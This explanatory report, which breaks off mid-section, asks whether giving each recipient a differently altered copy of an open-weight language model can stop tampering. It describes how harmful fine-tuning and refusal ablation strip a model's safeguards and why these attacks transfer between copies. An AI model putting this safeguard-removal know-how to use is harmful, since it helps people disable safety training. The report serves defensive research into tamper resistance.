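# Why general tampering procedures may defeat per-recipient model variants

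## What are per-recipient model variants, and what are they meant to stop?

Per-recipient model variants are versions of one AI model that a developer alters slightly for each recipient. The variants perform about equally well at the same job, but the numbers inside them differ. They are meant to prevent an attack that strips the safety training from one copy from working on the others. Software engineers developed the idea to counter piracy and hacking, and researchers have since tried it on image classifiers. Language models raise a particular difficulty because the common methods of removing their safeguards calculate the necessary changes from whichever copy the attacker supplies.

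### Weights, safeguards and tampering

A large language model is a fixed computation with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers. Anyone with the weights file and enough computing power, called a weight holder here, can run, inspect and change the model. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model's answers, while others publish the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) defines open-weight models as those whose weights the public can download.

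Whether a developer hosts a model or publishes its weights determines what it can do later. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which runs on its own servers, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The company went back to the previous version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which Casper and colleagues report is downloaded more than three million times a month. As Hadley (2026) points out in *Guardrails Under Test*, the developer of a closed model can also see who is using it and for what. Once the weights are published, people can copy them without the developer knowing.

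Companies that serve their own models usually add filters, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers. Someone who holds the weights can run the model without those filters, leaving only the safeguard trained into the model itself, most often a tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Tampering means changing the weights, or the model's internal activations, to weaken this safeguard. Two methods of tampering matter most for per-recipient variants.

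One form of tampering is fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of examples. At each step, the training program measures how far the model's answers are from the examples and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. Businesses fine-tune models to suit their own work, but fine-tuning on examples of compliance with harmful requests gradually weakens a model's tendency to refuse them. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) note in *TAMPERBENCH*, a benchmark for tampering, that a few harmful examples can be enough and that even harmless training data can accidentally erode safeguards. Adjusting every weight in a large model takes a lot of memory, so people often train a low-rank adapter instead. This method freezes the original weights and trains only two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product is added to a large weight matrix *W* to give *W* + *BA*. Together, *B*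 and *A* contain far fewer numbers than *W*.

The other method is refusal ablation. As a model processes text, each layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Each list is a point in a high-dimensional space, and some directions in that space correspond to recognisable concepts or behaviours. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, examined 13 open chat models and found in each a single direction linked to refusal. Removing it from the activations largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, such as a question about the health benefits of yoga. Someone who holds the weights can remove the direction while the model runs or edit the weights to remove it permanently, with the same result and no further training. Hobbyists call the technique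 "abliteration".

### Break once, run everywhere

When every recipient has an identical file, an attack that works on one copy works on all of them. *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a 2002 Microsoft paper by Biddle, England and colleagues, describes this problem in copy protection as "break once, break everywhere" (more commonly "break once, run everywhere"). It calls a protection system weak against this if a break in one player works on every other player, and strong if the knowledge gained from one break is of no use elsewhere. Its example of a weak system is the scrambling on DVDs. The code that defeated it spread through websites, newsgroups and T-shirts, although distributing it was in principle a crime in the United States.

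To address the problem of identical copies, Anckaert, Jakubowski and Venkatesan proposed in *Proteus* that every user of a program get a different copy. In *The Superdiversifier*, Jacob, Jakubowski and colleagues described the ideal outcome as one in which crackers would have to spend as much effort on each copy as on the first.

A developer could apply the remedy to AI models in several ways. It could train each copy separately, which is very expensive for a large model. It could make a function-preserving change, rearranging the parameters so that the file differs but every output stays the same. Or it could start from one trained model and give each copy a somewhat different safeguard. All three require the developer to make a separate file for each recipient, which suits a model licensed to known customers better than one posted on a public website.

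Per-recipient variants cannot do much to stop people from sharing a tampered model. Wagner (2002), in *Cryptogram*, a post to a cryptography mailing list, made a similar point about Palladium, a Microsoft design in which each machine would protect its secrets with its own key. Breaking one machine would reveal nothing about the other machines' keys, but Wagner argued that a record company would gain little from this, because a song extracted from any one machine could spread around the world. Similarly, somebody who strips the safeguards from one variant can upload the result, and whoever downloads it has no need to attack their own copy. This sharing already happens on a large scale. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that Hugging Face held more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored" in July 2026.

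Unique copies might discourage some of this, since a leaked copy can be traced to the recipient who leaked it. Biddle and colleagues thought people would be uneasy about sharing a file that might identify them, but left open whether marked copies would deter theft. Either way, making copies differ in ways that interfere with tampering can help only against people who have to tamper with the copy they hold.

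### Three attacks on a variant

Whether variation helps depends on what passes from one copy to the next. It may be an input, a finished edit or a procedure.

*Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) aims to stop malicious inputs that work on one copy from working on another. In its example, an attacker buys a product that contains an image classifier, such as a self-driving car, and probes the classifier until a slightly altered road sign fools it. The attacker then leaves the sign where someone else's car will pass. If both cars run the same classifier, the sign is certain to fool the second one too. Zhang and colleagues changed the parameters of each copy so that different inputs would fool it. On a set of traffic-sign images, one kind of attack then carried over 0.5% of the time, compared with 6.5% between copies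 that had only been trained separately. For a language model, the equivalent would be a prompt that defeats the safeguard on the attacker's copy and that the attacker then sends to a chatbot running on another recipient's copy.

This is encouraging for variation, but the setting favors the defender. The attacker can query a copy and see its answers but cannot read its parameters, and has little access to the victim's copy. Zhang and colleagues suggest using protected hardware to keep the parameters hidden, but someone who holds the weights can already read them.

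A finished edit is a fixed change worked out on one copy and applied unaltered to another. Suppose the holder of copy *P* fine-tunes it into *P*′ to remove refusal, subtracts the old weights from the new ones, and publishes the difference. The holder of copy *Q* can add that difference to *Q*, giving *Q* + (*P*′ − *P*), and hope that refusal disappears there too. A refusal direction found in *P* can be reused on *Q* in the same way. The edit changes particular positions, so it works only to the extent that those positions do the same job in both copies. A developer who has rearranged *Q*'s internals therefore has a fair chance of making the edit fail.

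A procedure, such as harmful fine-tuning or refusal ablation, is a method that takes any copy as input and computes the edit for that copy. The holder of *P* publishes the program that produced the altered weights instead of the weights themselves. The holder of *Q* runs the program on *Q*, and it uses measurements of *Q*'s own answers or activations to compute an edit that fits *Q*. The program uses no numbers from *P*, so it doesn't matter that those numbers differ in *Q*.

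From here on, this report focuses mainly on procedures that each holder runs afresh, because they are the hardest case for the proposal. To stop a malicious input or a finished edit, the developer needs copies that differ in the right places, but to stop a procedure, the developer needs every copy to resist it, and a way around one copy's resistance must not help with the next. A procedure is general from the start, and variation protects people only if it makes attacks copy-specific, meaning that an attack that works on one copy needs substantial new work on any other.

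Attackers also benefit because recipients want to fine-tune their copies for legitimate purposes. Harmful fine-tuning uses the same methods with different examples, so a developer cannot just make the weights hard to train. Breaking each copy may also take little effort. Casper and colleagues observe that even a model that resists thousands of steps of fine-tuning may be broken in minutes for tens of dollars. If variation achieved everything that Jacob and colleagues hoped for in software, every copy would cost as much to break as the first, but at fifty dollars a copy that would still be a weak barrier.

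### The attacker, and what counts as success

The attacker holds one complete copy and can read and change every number in it. Hossain and colleagues make the same assumption, which they describe as the worst case for open weights, and look for the greatest damage an attacker can do across many methods and settings. Searching through settings matters particularly for variants because a procedure may need retuning for a new copy, such as a different step size or layer. This retuning need not take any skill. Hossain and colleagues automated the search, with 40 trials for each pairing of model and attack in their main experiments. A variant that forces an attacker to retune may therefore add little beyond some computing time.

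The attacker also acts after release, when the developer can no longer step in. Thinking Machines Lab, which publishes such models itself, accepts in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) that release is irreversible. This rules out defences that supervise fine-tuning while it happens or repair the model afterwards, because both require control over the computer that does the training. Any protection that a variant offers must therefore be in the weights when the developer releases them. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo the safeguards of any model, so a defence can only make the attacker's work harder.

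Finally, the attacker wants a model that complies and is still capable. When OpenAI studied the risks of releasing gpt-oss for *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025), its researchers considered this kind of attacker and fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Removing refusals alone would have missed much of the danger in those areas.

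One of the two main ways researchers measure compliance is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the attacked model answers. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026), for example, reports that refusal ablation raised the rate from 13% to 85% on one set of requests for a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters. The measure is easy to understand but crude, because each answer counts as either a success or a failure, and a vague answer may count as much as a useful one.

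The StrongREJECT score is finer. A grading program, usually another language model, marks each answer between 0 and 1 according to whether it complies and how specific and convincing it is. The score should still be compared with a baseline. Hossain and colleagues found that Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 before tampering, so much of its 0.90 afterwards reflects safeguards that were already weak. Increases in the score under tampering correlated with increases on three other tests of harm at between 0.54 and 0.71, which is a fair correlation but not strong enough to treat the tests as interchangeable.

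Neither measure tests general ability, and an attacker who maximizes compliance can severely damage that ability. Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, for the highest possible StrongREJECT score and ignored everything else. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 59% to 18%. A model in that state may agree to any request but give little useful help. They therefore count only attacks that lower the exam score by no more than a tenth of its original value, which for Qwen3-8B means staying above roughly 53%. The exam is a reasonable proxy for general ability. When its score fell by a tenth or more, scores on tests of instruction-following, conversation, mathematics and coding each fell by at least as much in 79 to 89% of cases. Even with this limit, at least one attack raised the StrongREJECT score above 0.74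 for each of the 21 models in their main comparison.

Developers also need the capability condition, because they could make a model resist tampering by making it less capable. One defended version of Llama 3 in the same comparison, trained with a method called TAR to withstand simulated attacks, had a worst-case StrongREJECT score 0.12 below that of the ordinary version. But before any attack, it scored about 18% on the exam, compared with about 45% for the ordinary version, so few recipients would want a variant like it.

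## What does a tampering procedure need to know about the copy it is used on?

A tampering procedure requires almost no advance information about a copy, because whoever holds the copy can run it and measure whatever else the procedure requires. This is the main reason to doubt that differences between copies will stop a procedure from working.

### Finished edits and procedures

The copies *P* and *Q* are long lists of parameters. A finished edit is a list *d* of the same length, and applying it to *Q* gives *Q* + *d*. A procedure is a function *A*(*w*, *D*) that takes a copy *w* and some data *D* and returns the edit for that copy. The finished edit that the holder of *P* publishes is a single value of this function, *d* = *A*(*P*, *D*).

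The holder of *Q* therefore has two options:

- apply the finished edit, which gives *Q* + *A*(*P*, *D*)
- run the procedure, which gives *Q* + *A*(*Q*, *D*)

*P* appears in the first result but not the second, so if the procedure fails on *Q*, the cause must be in *Q* alone.

The only information the holder of *Q* might reuse from *P* is the procedure's settings, such as a step size or layer that worked on *P*. Retuning replaces these settings and requires only *Q*.

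### What fine-tuning takes from the copy

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga et al., 2026), a study of defences against harmful fine-tuning, lists what the attacker controls: the training data, the objective, the optimizer (the rule that turns measurements into updates), the schedule of step sizes and the number of updates. An attacker can choose most of these before seeing the copy. The data are harmful requests paired with compliant answers, ordinary text that contains nothing about any copy's parameters. The objective is a loss, *L*, a number that measures how improbable those answers are under the model.

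The copy supplies everything else. The training program runs the examples through it, computes the loss and works backwards through the layers to find the gradient, ∇*L*. The gradient has one entry for each parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased. In the simplest version, the program then moves every parameter a small step in the opposite direction, with *η* as the step size:

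*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ − *η*∇*L*(*w*ₜ)

After *n* steps, the whole edit is the sum of the individual steps:

*A*(*w*₀, *D*) = −*η*[∇*L*(*w*₀) + ∇*L*(*w*₁) + … + ∇*L*(*w*ₙ₋₁)]

Every term is a gradient measured on the copy at that moment. Most optimizers used in practice also keep a running memory of earlier gradients. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) covers these optimizers with a general formula in which each update depends only on the parameters and gradients so far in the same run, and so uses nothing from another copy. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) defines a fine-tuning attack in similar terms, starting from the released parameters, and measures resistance by counting the updates until the loss on the attacker's data falls below a chosen threshold.

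### What refusal ablation takes from the copy

Refusal ablation requires less. As Arditi and colleagues point out, fine-tuning away refusal takes examples of harmful answers, while their method uses only the instructions and computes no gradients. Here *D* is two groups of prompts, one harmful and one harmless. The holder runs both groups through the copy, records the activations at some layer and averages them within each group. The refusal direction is the difference between the averages:

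*r*(*w*) = mean activation on harmful prompts − mean activation on harmless prompts

Removing the direction means subtracting the part of each activation that lies along *r*. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* describes the method as a function that takes these same inputs, a model and two sets of text, and returns an edited model.

The exact prompts seem to matter little. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports repeating the calculation on 100 small random subsets of prompts. The resulting directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the reference direction, and the lowest was 0.90, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. A holder therefore has little need to tailor the prompts to the copy.

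A layer with only two activations shows why recomputing the direction matters. Suppose that in *P* the harmful prompts produce (3, 1) on average and the harmless ones (1, 1). The direction is the difference, (2, 0), and removing it erases the first activation. The developer makes *Q* by swapping the two neurons along with their connections, so *Q* produces (1, 3) for harmful prompts and (1, 1) for harmless ones. Reusing *P*'s direction on *Q* erases the first activation, which is the same for both groups, and leaves the difference between them intact. Recomputing the direction on *Q* gives (0, 2), and removing that erases the second activation, where the groups differ.

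### What the attacker can do without

Neither method requires the attacker to know any neuron's position. If a developer reorders the neurons, the gradients and mean activations move with them. The attacker also has no use for the numerical values in another copy, or for the developer's random seed, the number that would be used to generate the differences between copies.

The seed resembles a secret key, but keeping it secret does not stop an attacker from measuring a model variant's activations and gradients, because a recipient has to be able to run the variant without the seed. Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, invokes Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure when everything except the key is public. Encryption meets this standard because nobody can read the message without the key.

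Both methods do require software that can run the copy and expose its internals. Young tried four ablation programs on 16 models from a range of developers. One ran on all 16, while another ran on only five because it depended on a library that supported few of the architectures. Copies of one model would normally share an architecture, so software that handles one should handle the rest.

### A model with two parameters

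A model with two parameters, *a* and *b*, and output *ab* is enough to show the difference between an edit and a procedure. An output of 1 stands for refusal and an output of 2 for compliance. The attacker's loss is half the squared error, *L* = ½(*ab* − 2)², and the step size is 0.1. The gradient is (*ab* − 2)*b* for *a* and (*ab* − 2)*a* for *b*.

Copy *P* is (1, 1), so its output is 1 and both entries of its gradient are −1. One step adds 0.1 to each parameter, giving (1.1, 1.1) and an output of 1.21, which is closer to the target. Copy *Q* is (−1, −1). Its output is also 1, so nobody could tell the two copies apart by using them. But both entries of its gradient are +1, so its step subtracts 0.1 from each parameter.

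| | Copy *P* | Copy *Q* |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters at release | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| Output at release | 1 | 1 |
| After the finished edit from *P*, (+0.1, +0.1) | (1.1, 1.1), output 1.21 | (−0.9, −0.9), output 0.81 |
| After running the procedure on the copy itself | (1.1, 1.1), output 1.21 | (−1.1, −1.1), output 1.21 |

The finished edit pushes *Q* away from the target, while recomputing the step on *Q* works exactly as well as it did on *P*. Training for longer widens the gap. Repeated steps bring *P* to about (1.414, 1.414), where the output is 2, so the finished edit is roughly (+0.414, +0.414). Adding that edit to *Q* gives an output of only 0.34. Recomputing each step on *Q* instead takes it to about (−1.414, −1.414), where the output is also 2.

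*Q* is an instance of a general rule that *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) describes for a network of two linear layers. A developer can multiply the first layer by any invertible matrix and the second by the matrix's inverse without changing the output. In the toy model, the matrix is the number −1. A sign flip is an easy case for the attacker because it leaves the size of every gradient unchanged. But copies with rescaled parameters can train differently, as Kim shows.

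### What a copy-specific procedure would be

A procedure that succeeds on *P*, leaving a model that is both compliant and capable, is copy-specific if it also meets two conditions. First, it fails on nearly every other copy under all the settings that a holder could try with little effort. Second, finding a procedure that succeeds on one of those copies takes about as much effort as finding the first one did, even for someone who knows how *P* was broken.

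This definition excludes a procedure that fails on every copy. Such a failure would mean that the safeguard is robust, and the developer could get the same protection by giving everyone an identical file.

It also excludes a procedure that only needs retuning, because an automated search for settings, like the one Hossain and colleagues ran, is itself a function of *w* and *D*.

Copy-specific procedures are easy to write. For example, a program could check whether the file it receives is *P*, add *d* if it is, and otherwise do nothing. This would not help the developer, because the holder of *Q* would use a different program. Variation protects the copies only if every practical procedure is copy-specific, including those nobody has invented yet.

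### How a procedure can still fail

A procedure can still fail when it is run on the right copy. The two methods rely on some or all of four assumptions: that the copy has usable gradients, that the holder can find suitable settings, that the safeguard takes the expected form, and that the capability the attacker wants is still in the weights.

Fine-tuning makes no progress where the gradient is zero. Rosati and colleagues illustrate this with a model that multiplies its input by *a*·*b*, where the attacker wants the product to be 1. Copies with (*a*, *b*) set to (0, 1) and (0, 0) both output zero for every input. One gradient step of size 1 from (0, 1) reaches the target, but the parameters never move from (0, 0) because the gradient for each parameter is multiplied by the other parameter, which is zero.

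A developer can try to create something similar by placing a real model on a plateau, where harmful gradients are small. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) simulate one small step of harmful fine-tuning during safety training and penalize any resulting fall in the harmful loss. For a step of length *ρ*, the fall is roughly *ρ* times the length of the gradient, so the penalty shrinks the gradient. Their mathematical bounds assume a bowl-shaped loss and include the gradient at each step of the attack, but the penalty acts only near the released parameters. Zloczower and colleagues argue that an attacker who keeps training can leave such a region.

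The two-parameter model behaves this way if it starts at (0.01, 0.01). With a target of 2 and a step size of 0.1, its output is still below 0.01 after 10 steps but has passed 1.21 after 28. The plateau adds some computing time for the attacker. It need not hinder refusal ablation at all, since that method uses no gradients.

Unsuitable settings can also defeat a procedure that would otherwise work. With a step size of 1 instead of 0.1, the toy model moves from (1, 1) to (2, 2), where its output is 4, and then alternates forever between (−2, −2) and (2, 2). Nguyen and colleagues prove that, in the bowl-shaped case, a step lowers the loss if its size is below 2 divided by the largest curvature. Near the target in the toy model, that curvature is 4, so the limit is 0.5.

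A developer could therefore raise the curvature until any safe training step is too small to make much progress. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, do this without changing the model's outputs. They also prove that an attacker who knows enough can restore fast training, but this requires a linear increase in the model's size.

For refusal ablation, the setting that matters most is the layer. The search for good settings can be short. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, ten settings chosen with the help of trial prompts achieved on average 85% of the success rate of all 96. But retuning does not always preserve the model's behavior on harmless prompts. One program Young tested searches for settings separately on each model. Across eight models, it shifted first-word predictions on harmless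 prompts by a KL divergence of 0.04 to 1.65, where 0 means no change. Young counts values below 0.1 as excellent preservation and values above 1 as a significant change. Those models were unrelated, and copies of a single model might well vary less.

The form of the safeguard matters mainly for refusal ablation, which works only if refusal depends on something that the difference between two averages can pick out. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* finds one direction by comparing refused harmful prompts with answered harmless ones, and another by comparing refused harmless prompts with answered harmless ones. The two directions have an average cosine similarity of only about 0.10. The usual calculation may therefore find something closer to "this request is harmful" than to refusal in general. Arditi and colleagues say that their "refusal direction" could represent a concept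 such as harm or danger. A developer might also spread refusal over several directions, or over many words of the answer, so that removing one direction leaves much of it in place.

Fine-tuning depends less on the safeguard's form because the loss is computed only from the model's answers. Gradient updates change whichever parameters affect those answers, so the attacker does not need to know how refusal works inside the copy.

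Finally, the attacker needs a model that is capable as well as compliant. Refusal ablation adds no knowledge, so a model that never learned a dangerous skill will stop refusing but still lack the skill. Some defences aim for a similar result after fine-tuning by linking harmful behaviour to general ability, a strategy that Zloczower and colleagues call self-destruction. In one version, the developer trains the model so that a training step that lowers the loss on harmful answers raises the loss on ordinary tasks.

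Fine-tuning can sometimes restore a missing capability, because the attacker's data may contain what the weights lack. In their work on removed information, Rosati and colleagues construct a model whose outputs reveal nothing about the correct answers, but one step of training makes its answers perfect. The model has a single parameter, which starts at zero, and the input already contains the answer. Restoring real expertise would take far more data. But if leaving out a dangerous capability does keep a model safe, the developer can leave it out of every copy and doesn't need to make the copies different.

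## How did software attackers cope with copies that differ?

Attackers coped mainly by learning to examine the copy they were attacking. Varying a program worked well against attackers who had to prepare without seeing their target. It worked much less well once they could read the target's memory, and it never protected against flaws in what a program does. Someone who holds a model's weights can read the whole model from the start, so most of the successes of varying software do not carry over to defending models against tampering.

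### What variation takes away from an attacker

A running program keeps its instructions and data in memory, where every item has a numbered address. Many attacks start from a bug that lets an outsider overwrite part of that memory and redirect the program. Modern operating systems block data from being run as code, so attackers usually make the program run fragments of its own instructions that together do what they want. This is called a code-reuse attack, and the attacker needs the fragments' addresses to carry it out. If every machine runs an identical program in an identical layout, addresses learned on one machine work on all of them. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Address Space Layout Randomization*, give the example of Slammer, a worm that infected 75,000 database servers using the same code on each.

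Larsen, Homescu and colleagues, in *SoK*, a 2014 survey of software diversity, catalogue the changes that developers can make automatically. Anckaert, Jakubowski and colleagues (2007), in *Run-Time Randomization to Mitigate Tampering*, add variation during a single run. Each kind of change invalidates different knowledge:

| What varies | Example | What the attacker can no longer rely on |
|---|---|---|
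| Memory layout | Loading each library at a random address | Addresses learned on another machine |
| Instructions | Replacing an addition with a negation and a subtraction | The exact bytes, and the fragments they form |
| Code structure | Reordering, merging or splitting functions | Distances between parts, and matches between two versions |
| Encoding | Scrambling instructions with a random key until they run | Injected instructions running as written |
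| Execution | Choosing between equivalent pieces of code during a run | Repeating a run exactly |

Changing a program protects it only against attacks that depend on what was changed. Multicompiler, an open-source tool, uses random seeds to generate different versions of a program. *Protecting Cryptographic Libraries against Side-Channel and Code-Reuse Attacks* (2024) judges it suitable against code-reuse attacks but inefficient against attacks that infer secrets from a program's timing. To counter timing attacks, the tool inserts random memory operations, which can make a program up to eight times slower.

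The Microsoft work on individualized copies addresses an attack very like a finished edit. Some cracking tools scan a program for a known pattern of bytes, such as a licence check, and overwrite it. Jacob and colleagues built a program that searches for different instructions with the same effect. Given three instructions that swap two values, it found 2,426 equivalent sequences of up to five instructions. A tool that looks for the original bytes will miss a copy that uses one of these sequences. An attacker could convert every copy to a standard form before searching, but Jacob and colleagues thought this was unlikely to work if the developer combined several kinds of change.

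The timing of the variation also matters. The operating system usually randomizes addresses as it loads a program, so every customer can receive the same file. Larsen and colleagues point out that this does nothing to stop customers from tampering, because customers can inspect the file before loading it or turn the randomization off. To hinder them, the developer has to vary the file before distributing it, as with per-recipient model variants. This is affordable for software. In *Large-scale Automated Software Diversity*, Homescu, Jackson and colleagues (2015) estimated that compiling a million different copies of the Firefox browser would cost roughly $7,000 to $13,500, depending on the type of cloud server.

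### Attackers who had to guess

Variation has worked well against attackers who cannot see the target. Homescu and colleagues report that their compiler affected up to 99.99% of the code fragments that attackers could reuse, while slowing programs by about 5%. A list of the fragments in one copy would be almost useless for attacking another.

A hidden memory layout is harder to guess when more layouts are possible. In *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004) attacked a web server on a 32-bit Linux machine, where the system shifted the libraries by one of 65,536 possible amounts. A wrong guess crashed the process handling the request, but the server replaced it with another that had the same layout, so the attacker could keep trying. The attack took 216 seconds on average to find the right shift and take control. The same procedure, though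 slow, would work on any machine with this protection, because it measured the one number that differed between them.

Changing the layout more often would at most have doubled the attacker's work. With *N* equally likely positions, an attacker who tries them in turn needs (*N* + 1)/2 guesses on average. If the system picks a new position after every guess, the attacker can never rule one out, and the average rises to *N*.

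Adding positions helps far more. Shacham and colleagues expected 64-bit machines to have at least 40 bits of the address available for randomization, which allows about a trillion positions. At the speed of their experiment, the average search would take more than a century and cause so many crashes that they would be hard to miss. They concluded that their attack was ineffective on such machines. Variation succeeded here without changing what the program did.

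### Attackers who could read the target

Many programs also have bugs that leak their memory. Ordinary address randomization moves each library as a block, so a single leaked address reveals the position of everything in that library. Researchers responded by shuffling functions and even individual instructions, so that one address would reveal little about the rest.

Snow, Monrose and colleagues, in *Just-In-Time Code Reuse* (2013), defeated this by using the same leak repeatedly. Starting from one known address, their program followed references through the target's memory, collected usable fragments and assembled the attack while the target was still running. It needed no list of fragments prepared in advance, so it didn't matter how finely the developer had shuffled the code. Complete attacks on versions of Internet Explorer took 2.3 to 22.5 seconds. The 22.5-second attack is more realistic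 because it used a real flaw, while the faster runs used a browser plug-in that the researchers had built with a leak in it.

Snow and colleagues also tested the search on 52 libraries that a randomizing tool had rewritten. Earlier work had found that the tool eliminated about 10% of useful fragments and probably broke another 80%, enough to ruin most lists of fragments made from a different copy. But Snow and colleagues found slightly more usable fragments in the rewritten libraries than in the originals, because the rewriting had created new ones. They ran this comparison on saved memory, since the applications they had randomized would not run properly. Even so, the rewriting removed particular fragments without making usable ones scarce, so breaking a finished attack is poor evidence that a defense will stop a procedure that searches each copy afresh.

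Defenders then tried to stop programs from revealing their layout. Braden, Crane and colleagues argued in 2016 that randomization is effective only if the layout cannot leak. *Address-Oblivious Code Reuse* (Rudd, Skowyra and colleagues, 2017) described attacks that do not need to know any code addresses. A program has to keep pointers to its own code to run, and an attacker who can recognise the right ones can reuse them without learning where they lead. The team demonstrated this on two widely used web servers, including ones with defences designed to withstand leaks.

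Berlakovich and Brunthaler (2023), in *R2C*, replied that these attacks set no fundamental limit on diversity and that the mistake was to vary the code without varying the data. Their own defence varies both and slows programs by 6.6 to 8.5%. *LIPPEN* (2026) describes Morpheus, a hardware design that makes leaked information go out of date by changing its secret offsets every 50 milliseconds. The attacks Snow and colleagues timed on Internet Explorer all took much longer than that. Ordinary address randomization is still widely used, but *LIPPEN* notes that it gives only probabilistic protection and fails once an attacker learns or guesses the layout.

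### Flaws in what a program does

Some flaws would remain exploitable even if a program's layout were perfectly hidden. If a program lets in anyone who leaves the password blank, a blank password will still open every copy after a developer moves its functions, substitutes its instructions and scrambles its memory. This is a logic flaw, a mistake in what the program does, so exploiting it doesn't depend on where the program's parts lie, as a code-reuse attack does.

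Automatic variation preserves logic flaws by design. Pucella and Schneider, in *Independence From Obfuscation*, define copies as diverse to the extent that they have the same functionality but differ in implementation details. Larsen and colleagues explain that a compiler has no information about a program's purpose, so it can only make changes that provably preserve the program's behavior. That generally rules out changing the algorithm, so the mistakes remain. For the same reason, they warn that counting possible copies overstates security, since two different copies can be open to the same attack.

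An older method does vary the logic by having separate teams write the same program independently, in the hope that they will make different mistakes. Larsen and colleagues consider this far too expensive outside specialized fields such as aerospace.

A model's weakness to tampering partly resembles each kind of flaw. A finished edit depends on the model's layout. Harmful fine-tuning is more like an attack on a logic flaw, because training on examples changes the behavior of every ordinary copy, however its weights are arranged. The match is imperfect, since copies with identical outputs can still train differently. The weakness also has no simple repair, because recipients want models they can train, whereas a programmer can correct the password check without upsetting any honest user.

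### The owner of the copy

The attackers in most of this research are outsiders who need one bug to get in and usually another to see the program's layout. Their failed attempts may crash the target and alert its owner. Someone who has a model's weights faces none of these difficulties. Larsen and colleagues state that diversity requires each program's implementation to stay private, but a recipient who downloads a model variant has its entire implementation.

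A closer comparison is with someone who tampers with software on their own computer, for example to remove a licence check. Anckaert and colleagues describe this work as a cycle of locating the code responsible for the unwanted behavior, altering it, and testing the result. They consider address randomization less useful here because it is performed by the operating system, which the attacker controls. They instead build the variation into the program, which duplicates pieces of its code, makes the duplicates differ, and chooses among them as it runs. The attacker then has trouble repeating a run to find the right code, and a change that seems to work may fail on other inputs or other computers.

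In their tests, this made programs about 7% slower and a quarter larger. They acknowledged that an owner could make each run repeatable again by recording and replaying everything that enters the program, though this would take a lot of memory. They did not expect to prevent tampering altogether. They observed that no protection under active attack had stayed unbroken for long, so they aimed to limit how widely and for how long a successful break would be useful.

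Abrath, Coppens and colleagues (2020), in *Code Renewability for Native Software Protection*, also assume an attacker with full control of the software and the machine. Their defense keeps part of the program on a server and sends the customer fresh, differing pieces while the program runs, so that what the attacker has learned soon goes out of date. This defense works only for applications that are always online. Someone with a complete set of weights can disconnect the computer and study the same copy for as long as they like.

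Weight holders have a further advantage over software crackers, because they can automate the search for what to change. Changing one byte of a program usually gives little indication of what to change next, so a cracker has to work out what the code does. Anckaert and colleagues relied on this difficulty. They noted that no automatic method can find every duplicate of a piece of code in all cases, so an attacker may have to repeat slow work for each duplicate. Fine-tuning avoids this work, because the gradient shows which parameters to change in any ordinary copy. The hope that each copy would take as much effort to break as the first was therefore more reasonable for software than it is for models.

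A model's developer can vary copies more freely than a compiler can, because two copies of a model can give somewhat different answers and still be equally useful. Software copies may fail unless they behave identically. The developer can therefore vary how the safeguard works as well as where its parts are, and can do it through training instead of hiring a separate team for each copy.

The successes of software variation apply most directly to attacks prepared without the target copy. Someone who prepares a malicious prompt or a finished edit for other recipients' copies is much like an attacker with a list of addresses from the wrong machine. A recipient who runs a procedure on their own copy is in the position of Snow and colleagues, except that the recipient does not need a leak.

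## Do malicious inputs and finished edits carry over from one variant to another?

Malicious inputs and finished edits often carry over from one copy of a model to another, though less reliably as the copies differ more internally. In the best case, researchers have cut the share of malicious inputs that work on a second copy to below 1%, but an attacker who can study several full copies regains much of the lost success rate. Finished edits tend to keep working when moved between models that share most of their training, but can damage the model that receives them when the two don't. Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers or ordinary releases of language models, so it bears only indirectly on variants made to protect a safeguard.

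### A different classifier for each buyer

The traffic-sign experiment, in which one buyer of a classifier tries to fool another buyer's copy, is the most direct test of giving recipients different copies. In Zhang and colleagues' setup, the malicious buyer can submit around a million images to their own copy but sees only the label it returns for each. The buyer then gets one or a few chances to show an image to the victim's copy.

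Training a new copy for each buyer took a little over an hour, so the team looked for a way to make copies without training. Their "rewriters" keep the original classifier and add a second set of scores to its output, generated from a secret seed that differs for each buyer. In the most successful design, the added part compares the image with random patterns drawn from the seed, with different patterns for each class. The added scores rarely change which class wins on an ordinary photograph. An attack repeatedly makes small changes to the image to find a nearby point where the label flips. The added scores rise and fall so steeply that this search ends at one of their peaks or dips. Another buyer's copy has its peaks and dips elsewhere, so the altered image usually doesn't fool that copy.

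A second design, which adds no patterns, shuffles the classifier's own scores and mixes the shuffled scores back in with the originals. This secretly pairs each class with another class. To push an image out of its class, an attacker has to change the paired class's score as well, and the pairing differs from copy to copy.

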